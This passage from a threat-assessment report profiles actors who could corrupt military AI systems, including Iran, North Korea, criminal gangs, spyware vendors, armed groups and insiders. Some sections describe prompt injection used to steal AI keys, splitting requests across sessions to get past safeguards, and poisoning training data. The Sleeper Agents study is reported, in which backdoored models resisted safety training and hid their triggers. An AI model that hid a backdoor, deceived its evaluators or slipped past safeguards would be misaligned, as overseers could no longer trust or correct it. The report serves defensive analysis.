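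Large numbers of similar fake videos can mislead a retrieval system because the system tends to lose the details that make them look suspicious. A person who watches ten videos of military funerals may notice that the coffins look identical, but software that works from captions, posts and automatic descriptions receives ten passages from ten accounts, all reporting American deaths. The company Cyabra found 47 fake accounts whose videos of American casualties and grief drew more than 40 million views. Hundreds of those videos probably came from only two or three AI prompts. An assistant that treated each video as a separate source would wrongly count the repeated claims as independent confirmation.

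This problem is worse in the first hours after a strike, when there are few reliable reports. Every new event therefore briefly creates a data void like those that Russian propaganda exploits, and Iran can fill it quickly. Storm-2035, a network of fake accounts that had been promoting Scottish independence and attacking the British monarchy, switched to the war within 24 hours of the first strikes.

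A fake satellite image is more dangerous than an unreliable video because analysts use satellite images to check other evidence. Analysts can defend against this by recording how each image reached them. An image delivered by the satellite's operator deserves more trust than one copied from social media, even if the two look equally sharp.

The same care should apply to claims credited to well-known institutions. Anthropic found Iranian propagandists falsely crediting claims about the war to RAND, CSIS and Brookings, another American think tank. A search for expert opinion could easily retrieve their posts. If the ingestion software recorded CSIS as the source because the text mentioned it, the invented claim would gain CSIS's credibility.

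A filter that discarded everything suspicious might also remove genuine evidence. Iranian media used AI to exaggerate pro-government crowds, but some people also dismissed genuine New York Times photographs of such gatherings as fakes. There is no public case of Iranian footage misleading a military AI system, and most of it was plainly made for human audiences, but it could still end up in any corpus that takes in social media.

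### Hired under someone else's name

North Korea's best-known way into foreign companies is to have operatives apply for remote jobs using American identities that they steal or pay to borrow. The employer posts a laptop to an address in the United States, where a paid helper plugs it in and installs software that lets the operative control it from abroad while appearing to work in the United States. Investigators call a house full of these machines a laptop farm.

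The salaries help pay for North Korea's weapons programmes. The Justice Department estimates that the regime has trained and deployed thousands of such workers. One group used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get work at more than 100 companies and earned over $5 million, according to the department. Its victims included a defence contractor, according to the department's *New Jersey Man Pleads Guilty to Participating in Scheme to Generate Revenue*. In a separate case, one of the Americans who lent their identities was a serving soldier, who made more than $51,000, SecurityWeek reports.

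In the largest recent police action, in October 2026, US authorities charged 14 people, searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized about 187 computers (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*). Prosecutors allege that 12 of the accused held jobs at more than 70 companies between 2019 and 2025 and collected about $3 million. That is at most about $43,000 per company, which suggests that many of the jobs were short.

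The workers have adapted to better checks. According to the FBI, they now pay Americans to attend interviews and take drug tests, and they look for helpers who are short of money. Some hire freelancers in Pakistan, India or Nigeria to do the programming. After losing a job, some have threatened former managers or demanded payment for stolen data.

The case closest to military AI involves John Allen Kurrle Jr., a defence contractor with a top secret clearance. *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Kurrle let others use his name and clearance to apply for jobs in 2025. They sent at least 88 applications and received nine offers. One came from a company in Ventura, California, which hired "Kurrle" as a software engineer on a generative AI project for part of the US military.

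The company sent a laptop to Kurrle's house in Virginia and paid for 32 hours of induction. Then, on a video call to check the new engineer's right to work, staff noticed that the person on screen did not match Kurrle's age or appearance. They ended the contract before the impostor did any work on the military project. Kurrle pleaded guilty in October 2026. He does not dispute that the scheme probably benefited North Korea but says he did not know of the connection at the time.

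A background investigation had established that the real Kurrle could be trusted with secrets, but not whether he was the person typing. The borrowed clearance presumably made the application attractive for the kind of work a foreign intelligence service would want to see. An engineer doing that work might be able to read the index or change the labels that ingestion software puts on documents.

The impostor's motive is harder to know, because someone after a salary and someone after military secrets would have sent much the same application. Kapko thinks the impostor was trying to reach jobs of intelligence value through contractors, which offer the easiest way in. The choice of jobs fits that reading, but jobs that require a security clearance also pay well, and the nine offers ranged from $120,000 to $190,000 a year. The scheme performed badly, as its longest job lasted about three weeks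 and earned $4,800.

### Stolen defence files and tampered software

North Korean hackers also break into organisations that haven't hired them. In July 2024, US prosecutors charged Rim Jong Hyok, an alleged member of Andariel, a hacking group within North Korea's military intelligence service. They accused the group of locking American hospitals' computers for ransom and using the proceeds to pay for attacks on defence companies, NASA and two US Air Force bases. The hackers took more than 30 gigabytes of data from one American contractor, including unclassified technical information about materials used in military aircraft and satellites. Much of it dated from 2010 or earlier.

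The stolen files were old, so the theft is limited evidence of North Korea's reach. Andariel allegedly funded its espionage with crime, which means a ransom paid by a hospital could help finance an intrusion at a defence company. Defenders who treat criminals and spies as separate actors could miss this connection.

Tampering with shared software lets hackers reach many organisations through one supplier. In 2023, North Korean hackers hid malware in the desktop calling program made by 3CX, which had about 600,000 business customers. Some customers received it in what looked like a normal update. The security company Mandiant found that the hackers had entered 3CX through a trading program that an employee had installed, which had also been tampered with.

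Military AI systems also depend on software from many suppliers, so the same method could reach them. No public case shows North Korea doing this, but its hackers are approaching people who might build such systems. In September 2026, the United States and its allies warned of a group under North Korea's munitions ministry that poses as employers, including AI companies, to attack job seekers. Otto reports that the group has reached tens of thousands of job seekers and stolen data and cryptocurrency. An engineer who answered one of these offers on a work laptop could also expose their current employer.

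### Profiles of Iran and North Korea

Iran announces its strikes and sometimes exaggerates them, while North Korean workers need to hide who they are because they usually lose their income when the employer finds out. But Iran also hides some of its hacking behind fake activists, and North Korean workers have less reason to be discreet after they are dismissed.

RAND's theft-based scale fits Iran and North Korea awkwardly. An Iranian drone strike can destroy a data centre without any theft, and a mediocre North Korean programmer can gain the inside access that RAND places at OC3 by being hired.

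**Iran**

| Part of the profile | Judgement, December 2026 | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims in wartime | Disrupt services, raise the cost of supporting the United States, exaggerate Iranian successes | Announced and observed | High |
| Aims at other times | Track US forces and Iranian dissidents, prepare attacks on industry | Observed; state direction of the naval research is inferred | Moderate |
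| Operational capacity | OC3 routinely, OC4 for priorities | Inferred from known hacking operations | Moderate |
| Likely routes: hardware | Drones and missiles against data centres within range | Observed | High |
| Likely routes: text and images | Fake footage and claims falsely credited to research institutes | Observed in public media; use against military AI is inferred | High for public media, low for military AI |
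| Patience | Mixed: long-running fake accounts that can change subject within a day | Observed | Moderate |
| Tolerance of exposure | High for strikes, lower for hacking | Observed | High |
| Ability to corrupt a classified AI system | Unknown | No public case | Low |

**North Korea**

| Part of the profile | Judgement, December 2026 | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | Earn money for weapons programmes and steal defence technology | Observed | High |
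| Aims in a Korean war | Use existing access for sabotage | Inferred | Low |
| Operational capacity | OC3 routinely, OC4 for priorities | Inferred from the 3CX compromise and defence thefts | Moderate |
| Likely routes: staff | Remote jobs under borrowed or stolen identities, especially at contractors | Observed, including one hire for a military AI project | High |
| Likely routes: suppliers | Tampered software and fake job offers to engineers | Observed for companies; inferred for military AI | High for companies, low to moderate for military AI |
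| Patience | Years for the scheme, often only weeks for one job | Observed | High |
| Tolerance of exposure | Low while employed, higher after dismissal | Observed threats; caution while employed is inferred | Moderate |
| Ability to corrupt a classified AI system | Unknown | No public case; the impostor in the Kurrle case never began the military work | Low |

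## Criminals, hacktivists, spyware vendors and armed groups

Iran and North Korea have targeted American military computing through commercial data centres and contractors' hiring. Groups without state backing can try the same routes. No criminal gang, independent hacktivist, spyware vendor or armed group is publicly known to have attacked a military AI system. However, criminals have attacked commercial AI products, and some of their methods would work on any poorly secured tool that a headquarters or its contractors connect to the internet.

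### Criminals who steal AI keys

ShinyHunters is a loose criminal collective that steals data in bulk and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic describes several clusters of suspected affiliates, each with its own tools. Most of their break-ins began with passwords or access keys. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for keys that programmers had left in it.

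The attackers moved quickly once they had access. One affiliate used a single stolen developer token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In a breach of a business software company, attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours, so a security team that reviews its logs each morning might find the intruder only after the data is gone.

Another affiliate specialised in attacking suppliers. It broke into a company that provides software over the internet and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, who could be exposed without making any mistake themselves. It also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which keep users signed in without a password, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. MITRE also records that ShinyHunters used flaws in one company's source code to attack other companies.

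The affiliates also stole AI keys, which are codes that let a program use a customer's account with a model provider. One thief used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The customer whose key was stolen pays for the computing, and the activity appears to come from that customer. If criminals stole a defence contractor's key, investigators might at first suspect the contractor.

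Some criminals already use prompt injection to get such keys. A Russian-speaking actor that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 previously robbed hotel-booking and financial technology companies. It then planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated test environment and obtained the credentials stored there. Over about four days, the actor tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. Other criminals used prompt injection to take keys from services built on LiteLLM, software that passes requests to different AI models.

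These attacks are the best evidence that opportunists might attack a military agent. The Kessary assistant holds a password for a shipping database. If the assistant were reachable from the internet, a thief who had never heard of Kessary would still want that password.

### How stolen access could reach a state

Criminals check what they have stolen, estimate its resale value, and then use or sell it. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* describes a typical advertisement. In July 2026 a seller called "888" offered more than 35 gigabytes of source code and other material allegedly taken from the consulting company Accenture. The seller showed a sample list of files, a common way for credible sellers to win buyers' trust. A foreign intelligence service could answer such an advertisement through a middleman, and the seller might never learn who had bought the files.

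Public evidence for this last step is incomplete. Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* (2026) describes advanced hacking groups, some of them aligned with states, sharing access to networks they have already broken into. This sharing makes attacks harder to attribute, but it isn't the same as criminals selling access to a state.

Anthropic's report comes closer to showing stolen AI access reaching a state institution. It traced a grant application from a state-associated disease laboratory to an account that a reseller was sharing among more than a dozen customers. It also found that stolen AI keys often end up with fraudulent resellers. Stolen access could plausibly reach a state institution through that market, but neither finding shows a specific stolen key doing so. No public case shows access stolen from a military supplier reaching a foreign intelligence service either.

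A state may be able to get data stolen by criminals without paying for it. In September 2026 ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen data on almost every FBI agent. *ShinyHunters trades financial extortion for a reckless war of ego* (Kapko, 2026) reported that samples included agents' contact details and information about their families and assignments. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, pointed out that the samples had been on the group's internal forum, where anyone with access could copy them. *ShinyHunters says it won’t publish FBI data* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the group later called the affair a "marketing campaign" and promised not to publish the data, but that promise would not remove any copies others had already made.

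The theft also complicates the usual practice of listing money as criminals' aim. This time the gang demanded that the FBI withdraw or amend a public warning about the group. Researchers who track it were baffled, and one called the demand retaliation. A criminal profile should include pride as a possible motive for attacking a defence organisation.

### Hacktivists, real and invented

The most capable independent hacktivist in Anthropic's report was a French speaker who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. The actor used stolen AI keys to run the campaign for a month and breached at least 14 of 42 targets. The stolen data included about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some of which listed people's political opinions. The actor also tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would reinfect the systems.

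The actor's attack on a news organisation is the most relevant to a retrieval system. A script on the site collected technical details about thousands of readers' browsers while the actor looked for the editors' logins. Anthropic does not report any altered articles. But an intruder with an editor's password could change a story about Kessary on a genuine, long-trusted local site, and the headquarters' software would have no obvious basis for flagging it.

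Many hacktivist personas are run by states, and Russian intelligence services have used such fronts for at least a decade. Graphika's *Keeping Up With The Hacktivists* counts close to 700 groups monitored since 2022, including some state-run personas, and says the groups mainly seek attention. An independent group can usually attack only the systems it finds exposed, while a state-run persona may be able to use an intelligence service's stolen files and network access, even if its public posts look equally amateurish.

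Analysts judging whether a state directs a group look first at the group's behaviour. CSIS's *Beyond Hacktivism* treats the timing of attacks, the choice of targets, and the sharing of attack scripts between groups as signs of central direction in Iran's case. These signs are suggestive, but independent volunteers also react to the same news and copy one another's scripts. Technical records are usually stronger evidence. DomainTools' *MOIS Linked MOIST GRASSHOPPER / Homeland Justice / KarmaBelow80 / Handala Hackers* (2026) used internet address records and archived posts to connect three names to Iran's intelligence ministry. Analyst1 (2025) warns that claims of direct state involvement need the highest level of confidence.

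Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often these judgements are wrong. Analysts rarely learn the true answer, so they can't easily count their mistakes. In October 2026, for example, attacks on commercial refrigeration affected about 700 supermarkets across France. Russian-aligned groups claimed successes, while France formally blamed Shahid Kaveh, a group backed by the Iranian state. DomainTools found no independently verified evidence for either account. The owners had left the equipment on its default settings, which made the attacks so easy that the attackers' skill gave no clue to their identity.

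In a case like this, the profile should list the controller as unknown and describe both possibilities. The owners can change the default settings without knowing who attacked, but they need to know who it was to judge what the attackers might do next.

### Spyware vendors and their customers

Commercial spyware secretly copies messages, location data and sound from a phone. Companies sell it mainly to governments, and some also sell systems that profile people from their social media posts. A threat actor profile should describe the customer's aims, because the vendor's aim is revenue.

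In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it connects to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean vendor. The account's operator was building a platform to locate social media users in Iran and the Gulf, sort them into six groups, one of them military, and write briefings in formal Arabic. The operator had also prepared more than 255 fake accounts. A company brochure that journalists found in leaked Colombian military files also offered to use fake accounts to join private WhatsApp and Telegram groups and copy the member lists, followed by phishing and device hacking. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence of those later steps.

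A government with few engineers can now get similar capability from one person. Anthropic believes a consultant in Bamako used Claude to build Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can recognise a voice when the speaker changes SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and infer secret meetings from phone data. It runs on the customer's computers with local AI models, so banning the consultant's account did not switch it off. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, said AI makes state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

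Both cases concern surveillance of civilians, but the techniques would work on soldiers. If the Kessary headquarters were in a country with such a platform, the host government could see whose phones gathered there before an operation. An officer who photographed the assistant's answer and sent it to a colleague would expose that answer to phone spyware, however well the classified network was protected.

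Mali's platform depends on access to Malian phone networks, and the government could not easily get the same access in another country. Phone spyware is easier to use abroad because it attacks the device itself. Neither tool lets the buyer edit a classified corpus.

### Armed groups: rockets, decoys and hired news sites

Anthropic's clearest case of this kind is a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for weapons. Anthropic does not name the organisation behind the cell. The Houthi movement controls much of northern Yemen, so a link to it is plausible, but a profile should record that link as inferred.

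The cell was working on a guided rocket with a phone-class flight computer, a ballistic missile with an intended range of over 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. It used separate copies of Claude as programmer, researcher and reviewer. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests, but the cell hid its purpose and split the work across sessions. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. By the time of the ban, it had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

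This suggests that an armed group can take on engineering that once needed a larger staff, although none of it was an attack on an AI system. A missile with the 2,000-kilometre range the group wants could also reach the Gulf data centres that Iran's drones hit, but the only known test was of a much simpler rocket.

Decoys are a more practical option for a group without engineers. Building dummy cranes at Kessary would take carpenters and paint, and the group may already control the quay. Local knowledge would help it choose details that a satellite analyst expects to see. The exercise at Zhurihe suggests that decoys can fool AI-assisted targeting, but a professional army built those decoys and copied the signatures of real units. A wooden crane might fool a camera but not radar. No public case shows an armed group using decoys to mislead a military AI system.

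False online material can also be bought. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and changed their political slant to suit the paying customer. Some of the activity may have served customers with a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, but Anthropic could not identify those customers and found no evidence of government direction.

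Hardly anyone seems to have read the sites. As with the Pravda network, low readership would not protect a retrieval system, because the agency designed the articles to rank well in search engines. An armed group with money could buy similar coverage of Kessary without employing any writers. There is no public evidence that any armed group has done this to deceive a military AI system.

### How high to rank these groups

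The table gives a short profile of each group as of December 2026.

| Group | Aims | Operational capacity | Realistic access | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal gangs | Money, occasionally retaliation | OC3 | Contractors, shared suppliers, exposed AI keys and agents | Observed against companies and the FBI; inferred for military AI | High for suppliers, low for classified systems |
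| Independent hacktivists | Attention and political damage | OC2, or OC3 with AI agents | Public websites, including news sites a corpus may read | Observed against parties and media; inferred for military AI | Moderate |
| Customers of spyware vendors | Watch opponents, officials and soldiers | OC3, possibly higher against phones | Staff phones and local phone networks | Observed for civilians; inferred for military staff | Moderate |
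| Armed groups | Win a local war, deter foreign forces | OC2 to OC3 | Decoys, hired websites, rockets within range | Weapons work observed; the rest inferred | Low to moderate |

There is a good case for giving criminals, hacktivists, spyware vendors and armed groups low priority. None is known to have attacked military AI, and few could reach a classified network. Criminals would also struggle to make money from a false intelligence assessment of a port. Money spent defending against these groups can't be spent on stopping Russia or China, which are more patient and have better reasons to corrupt an assessment.

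Opportunistic attackers scan the internet and attack whatever is weak, so a defence system can become a target without anyone selecting it. *FBI Blames Contractor's Missed Patch for ShinyHunters Breach* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the FBI blamed its breach on an Accenture contractor who had missed a patch for PeopleSoft, a business software product. Prompt patching is not always enough. UT Austin RSOC's *A two-week head start* (2026) describes an extortion gang that exploited an unknown PeopleSoft flaw at American universities for nearly two weeks before a patch existed.

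One of two breaches reported in November 2026 affected an unclassified system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyse open sources. According to Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026), the tool searches public and commercial material, much like the open-web part of the Kessary assistant. A security adviser quoted by Starks in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (2026) said that seeing analysts' searches would reveal American priorities and blind spots, and that such systems are hard to secure because they must stay connected to the internet. Officials have not said whether the intruders saw any searches.

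The other breach hit Cloud One, the US Air Force's cloud platform, which hosts applications for command and control, logistics and personnel. The intruders reportedly reached its control plane, the software that manages the rest of the platform. The Air Force discovered them during an upgrade, possibly months after they entered. Classified and mission-critical systems were reportedly unaffected. Two specialists quoted in DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026) said the hackers probably hadn't needed AI. Nobody has publicly identified the intruders in either case, so the breaches are evidence of weak points but not of criminal or hacktivist involvement.

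The case for giving these actors low priority is the stronger one for false assessments, but not for theft or loss of service. Automated scanning makes an attempt almost certain against anything on the open internet, but the chance of access to a well-isolated classified index stays close to zero. Defenders who multiply the chances of an attempt, of access and of success could therefore rank the same gang near the top of the list for a contractor's test server and near the bottom for the index.

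## Insiders, contractors and suppliers as a way in

A criminal group that scans the internet has almost no chance of reaching an index on an isolated classified network, but the clerk who maintains the index has access to it every day. Even an isolated network needs people, software, models and data that come from outside.

Suppose the Kessary headquarters moved its assistant to a network with no outside connection. News and partner reports would still arrive in batches through a guarded transfer point. Contractors would still come in to install patches, and the ship-recognition model would still have been trained on satellite images bought from a company. The guards let all of this through because it is authorised, so an attacker who corrupts any of it at its source can leave the headquarters' own staff to bring it inside.

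The language model also comes from an outside supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Claude reached the Pentagon's national security systems. Anthropic delivered a finished model, which cloud companies and the Pentagon tested. After that, Anthropic could neither change the model nor see what users asked it. To provide an update, Anthropic had to train a new model, which went through the same tests. Cutting off the supplier's access after delivery does not address anything that entered the model earlier.

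### Recruited, aggrieved and careless insiders

A recruited insider works for somebody else, usually for money. Korbein Schultz, a US Army intelligence analyst, sold at least 92 sensitive military documents for about $42,000 to a buyer he believed had links to the Chinese government. The buyer had approached him through a freelancing website soon after he received his top secret clearance. In April 2025 a court sentenced him to seven years in prison.

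Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account while setting up his own AI company in China. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ambition seems to have mattered at least as much as recruitment, so a security team looking only for foreign handlers might have missed him.

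Aggrieved insiders want to do damage. Davis Lu, a programmer at the American manufacturer Eaton, lost responsibilities in a reorganisation and hid code in the company's systems to check whether his account was still active. When Eaton disabled the account in 2019, the code locked out thousands of users. A court sentenced Lu to four years in prison in August 2025. In December 2025 prosecutors charged twin brothers with deleting about 96 government databases shortly after a federal contractor dismissed them.

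Careless insiders give threat actors an opening, though the insiders themselves have no hostile aim and so are not strictly threat actors. Politico reported in January 2026 that the acting head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT.

Defenders need to look for these people in different ways. Someone paid by a foreign service wants the system to keep running, so the main trace is likely to be months of copying. An angry programmer is most dangerous around the day of dismissal, and cancelling their access before the dismissal meeting helps a great deal. Neither watching for long-term copying nor cancelling access at dismissal would have stopped the upload to ChatGPT.

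None of these cases involved a military AI system, but they show people stealing files, deleting records and planting hidden code, any of which would work against a corpus. An outsider who wants the Kessary assistant to give a false answer can usually only add material to the open-web part of the corpus. An administrator can mark the liaison officer's accurate report as superseded, so the search skips it, though anyone who checks will still find the file in place. The administrator can also raise the trust score of one local news site.

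An insider can do even more with an agent's settings. The agent reads standing instructions before every question, so one added sentence would affect every answer. Somebody with the right permissions could also let the agent use a new database, remove the human approval step for drone flights or stop the logging of certain actions. Each of these changes looks like maintenance, and the insider also knows which questions matter and when the landing is due, which an outsider would have to steal or guess. This may be why Conti, the US Army lawyer, considered a compromised engineer the method most likely to succeed, and why RAND's experts rated routes through people so highly. A false identity can put an outsider in the same position, as nearly happened with the North Korean job application to a military AI project.

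### Tools and libraries written elsewhere

Image-recognition models learn from labelled examples, such as photographs with a box drawn around every crane. MONAI Label is a free tool for adding such labels to medical scans. In September 2026, AI agents found a previously unknown flaw in it and used the flaw to write files to a victim's server, about 11 minutes after they began mapping the software. Amazon discovered the attack and made it public in November. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that the campaign lasted about 48 hours and targeted universities in East Asia outside mainland China. The human operator supplied a list of internet addresses and a goal, and the agents chose the steps. They later took full control of the server, and the operator sent them to a second university that ran the same tool.

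Amazon could watch all this because the operator had left the attack software open to the internet without a password, which let anyone read the operator's prompts and the agents' output. The evidence of what happened is therefore unusually strong, but the evidence of who did it is weaker. According to IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026), Amazon has moderate confidence that the operator was an unidentified actor with links to China, partly because of the language of the prompts and the time zone. A Chinese-speaking criminal would leave the same traces. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 23 November, which confirms that attackers used it but doesn't identify them.

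Nobody has reported that the agents changed any labels, and the universities were not military targets. The case matters to armed forces because anyone who controls a labelling tool's server can label a missile launcher as a lorry in a few hundred training images, and every model trained on those images will learn the mistake. Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, call this label flipping in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*. They argue that breaking into the software around a model is often more practical than the mathematical attacks that academics prefer.

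Attackers also tamper with software libraries, the ready-made code that programmers build into their own products. In March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an AI library, to the public repository where programmers get it. These versions stole passwords and cloud keys from computers that installed them. LiteLLM's developers traced the breach to Trivy, a compromised security scanner that they had run on their own code. The malicious versions were available for only a few hours, so a customer who waited a few days before installing updates would have avoided them.

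Smith and Ingram describe how, in late 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, one of the main tools for building AI. The installer gave the public copy priority over the genuine one, and the package sent usernames and private files to the attacker.

Network isolation would have limited the damage from both attacks, because the stolen data could not have left a network with no outside connection. It would not stop malicious code written to alter data inside the network. For example, a tampered library could drop every tenth document during ingestion without needing an outside connection.

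Model files can carry ordinary malware too. Some common formats let a file run code as soon as a computer loads it. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Researchers were still finding others a year later.

### How training data plants a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model predicts its training examples well. If a few hundred of those examples contain an odd phrase that is always followed by the same strange output, the model learns that link too. Because the phrase appears nowhere in the clean data, the rest of the training does little to undo it. Smith and Ingram reproduce an early demonstration in which a model recognised ordinary stop signs correctly but identified one with a yellow square stuck on it as a speed limit sign. A navy whose model was trained on bought images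 might find that a particular pattern of paint on a deck causes a similar error.

An attacker can plant training examples without breaking into an AI company. Most organisations can't afford to collect and label all their own data, so they use public or commercial collections. Some public collections are lists of web addresses, so whoever buys an expired address controls what is downloaded from it. Researchers showed in 2023 that for about $60 they could have bought enough expired addresses to control 0.01 per cent of one large image collection.

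In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to poison models of all four sizes tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need a fixed share of the training data, which would make bigger models harder to poison. Each document contained a made-up trigger followed by random text, and models trained on the 250 documents produced gibberish when they were given the trigger. A hundred documents did not work reliably. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training data.

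The experiment deliberately tested a narrow behaviour, the output of gibberish, which is harmless and easy to notice. It did not show that 250 documents could make a model produce convincing false information about a port. A 13-billion-parameter model is also small by current standards, and commercial developers filter their data and train their models further before release.

The same research also tested a more dangerous behaviour in fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were usually enough to make one of OpenAI's older models obey harmful requests when the trigger was present, even when the amount of clean data varied a hundredfold. This result is more worrying for a headquarters, which has no influence over what a company collects from the web but might well fine-tune a model on a few thousand of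 its own reports. A single contractor preparing those reports could add 90 poisoned examples.

### What tests of Chinese models can find

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appeal to a military that wants AI on its own isolated computers. Many of the best are Chinese. A planted backdoor is an obvious worry, but official tests so far have mostly not measured that risk.

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it had run on its own servers from downloaded copies. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions that led them away from the user's task. When CAISI used a common method of getting past safeguards, that model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious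 requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models.

These weaknesses are good reasons not to use those models to run an agent. But anybody can exploit them, and they don't show that DeepSeek or the Chinese state planted anything. CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, and the models it tested are more than a year old.

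The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote code with serious flaws 19 per cent of the time in ordinary tests, but 27 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this trigger-like behaviour was probably a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's line on political subjects. A saboteur could produce the same pattern, and someone who saw only the outputs could not tell which was the cause.

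Ordinary testing is poor at finding deliberate backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. When the researchers searched for bad behaviour and trained the models against it, some models learned to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. A later test of the models' internal activity caught the bad behaviour almost every time, but the researchers had planted those backdoors themselves, and a backdoor planted by an intelligence service may produce different activity.

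In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that searches a model's files for traces of a trigger. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. Because the scanner needs those files, a customer can use it on a Chinese model it has downloaded, but not on an American model it can only reach through the vendor's servers.

Testers can also miss a backdoor by examining a different version of the model from the one in use. Developers often compress a model so that it runs on smaller computers, and Smith and Ingram cite research in which compression activated the hidden behaviour. The full-size model would have passed every test. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of a backdoor without ruling one out, whichever country the model comes from.

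### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The central question in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is whether a supplier can count as a threat without having done anything hidden. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law had not anticipated such surveillance. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, set a deadline of 27 February 2026. That day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to switch, and Hegseth announced that his department would designate the company a supply chain risk.

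The Pentagon did not want commanders to need a company's permission for an operation. Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. In his memorandum justifying the designation, he also warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain backdoors.

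Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for its public statements. Its limits were contract terms it had no technical means to enforce. It had also passed an 18-month vetting process for work on top secret projects and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The two sides' accounts also differ over how Anthropic reacted to actual operations. The Guardian's *US military reportedly used Claude in Iran strikes despite Trump's ban* (2026) reports that the company objected to Claude's use in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. According to the court record, which does not name the operation, one executive questioned a use of Claude, and Amodei then told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

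Two courts have reached different results, and both rulings stand. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that this is because the Pentagon made two designations under different laws. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found one of them unlawful. The law behind that designation covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system, and Judge Rita Lin saw no articulable reason to expect sabotage from Anthropic. The government had first argued that the company might switch Claude off during an operation, and later that a future version might be delivered already poisoned.

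On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law does not cover a company that openly enforces limits on its product. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling requires no "evidence of hostility or bad motive", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree because it has reversed pro-government rulings in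 three major cases since 2018.

Research on backdoors gives the Pentagon a better technical argument than its own memorandum did. Lin noted that the record did not explain why testing each new model would be insufficient, and *Sleeper Agents* suggests why it might be. But the same argument applies to OpenAI, Google and every other supplier, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. A profile that singles out one company as hostile needs evidence of intent. The public record contains a contract dispute and some angry statements, but no evidence of sabotage.

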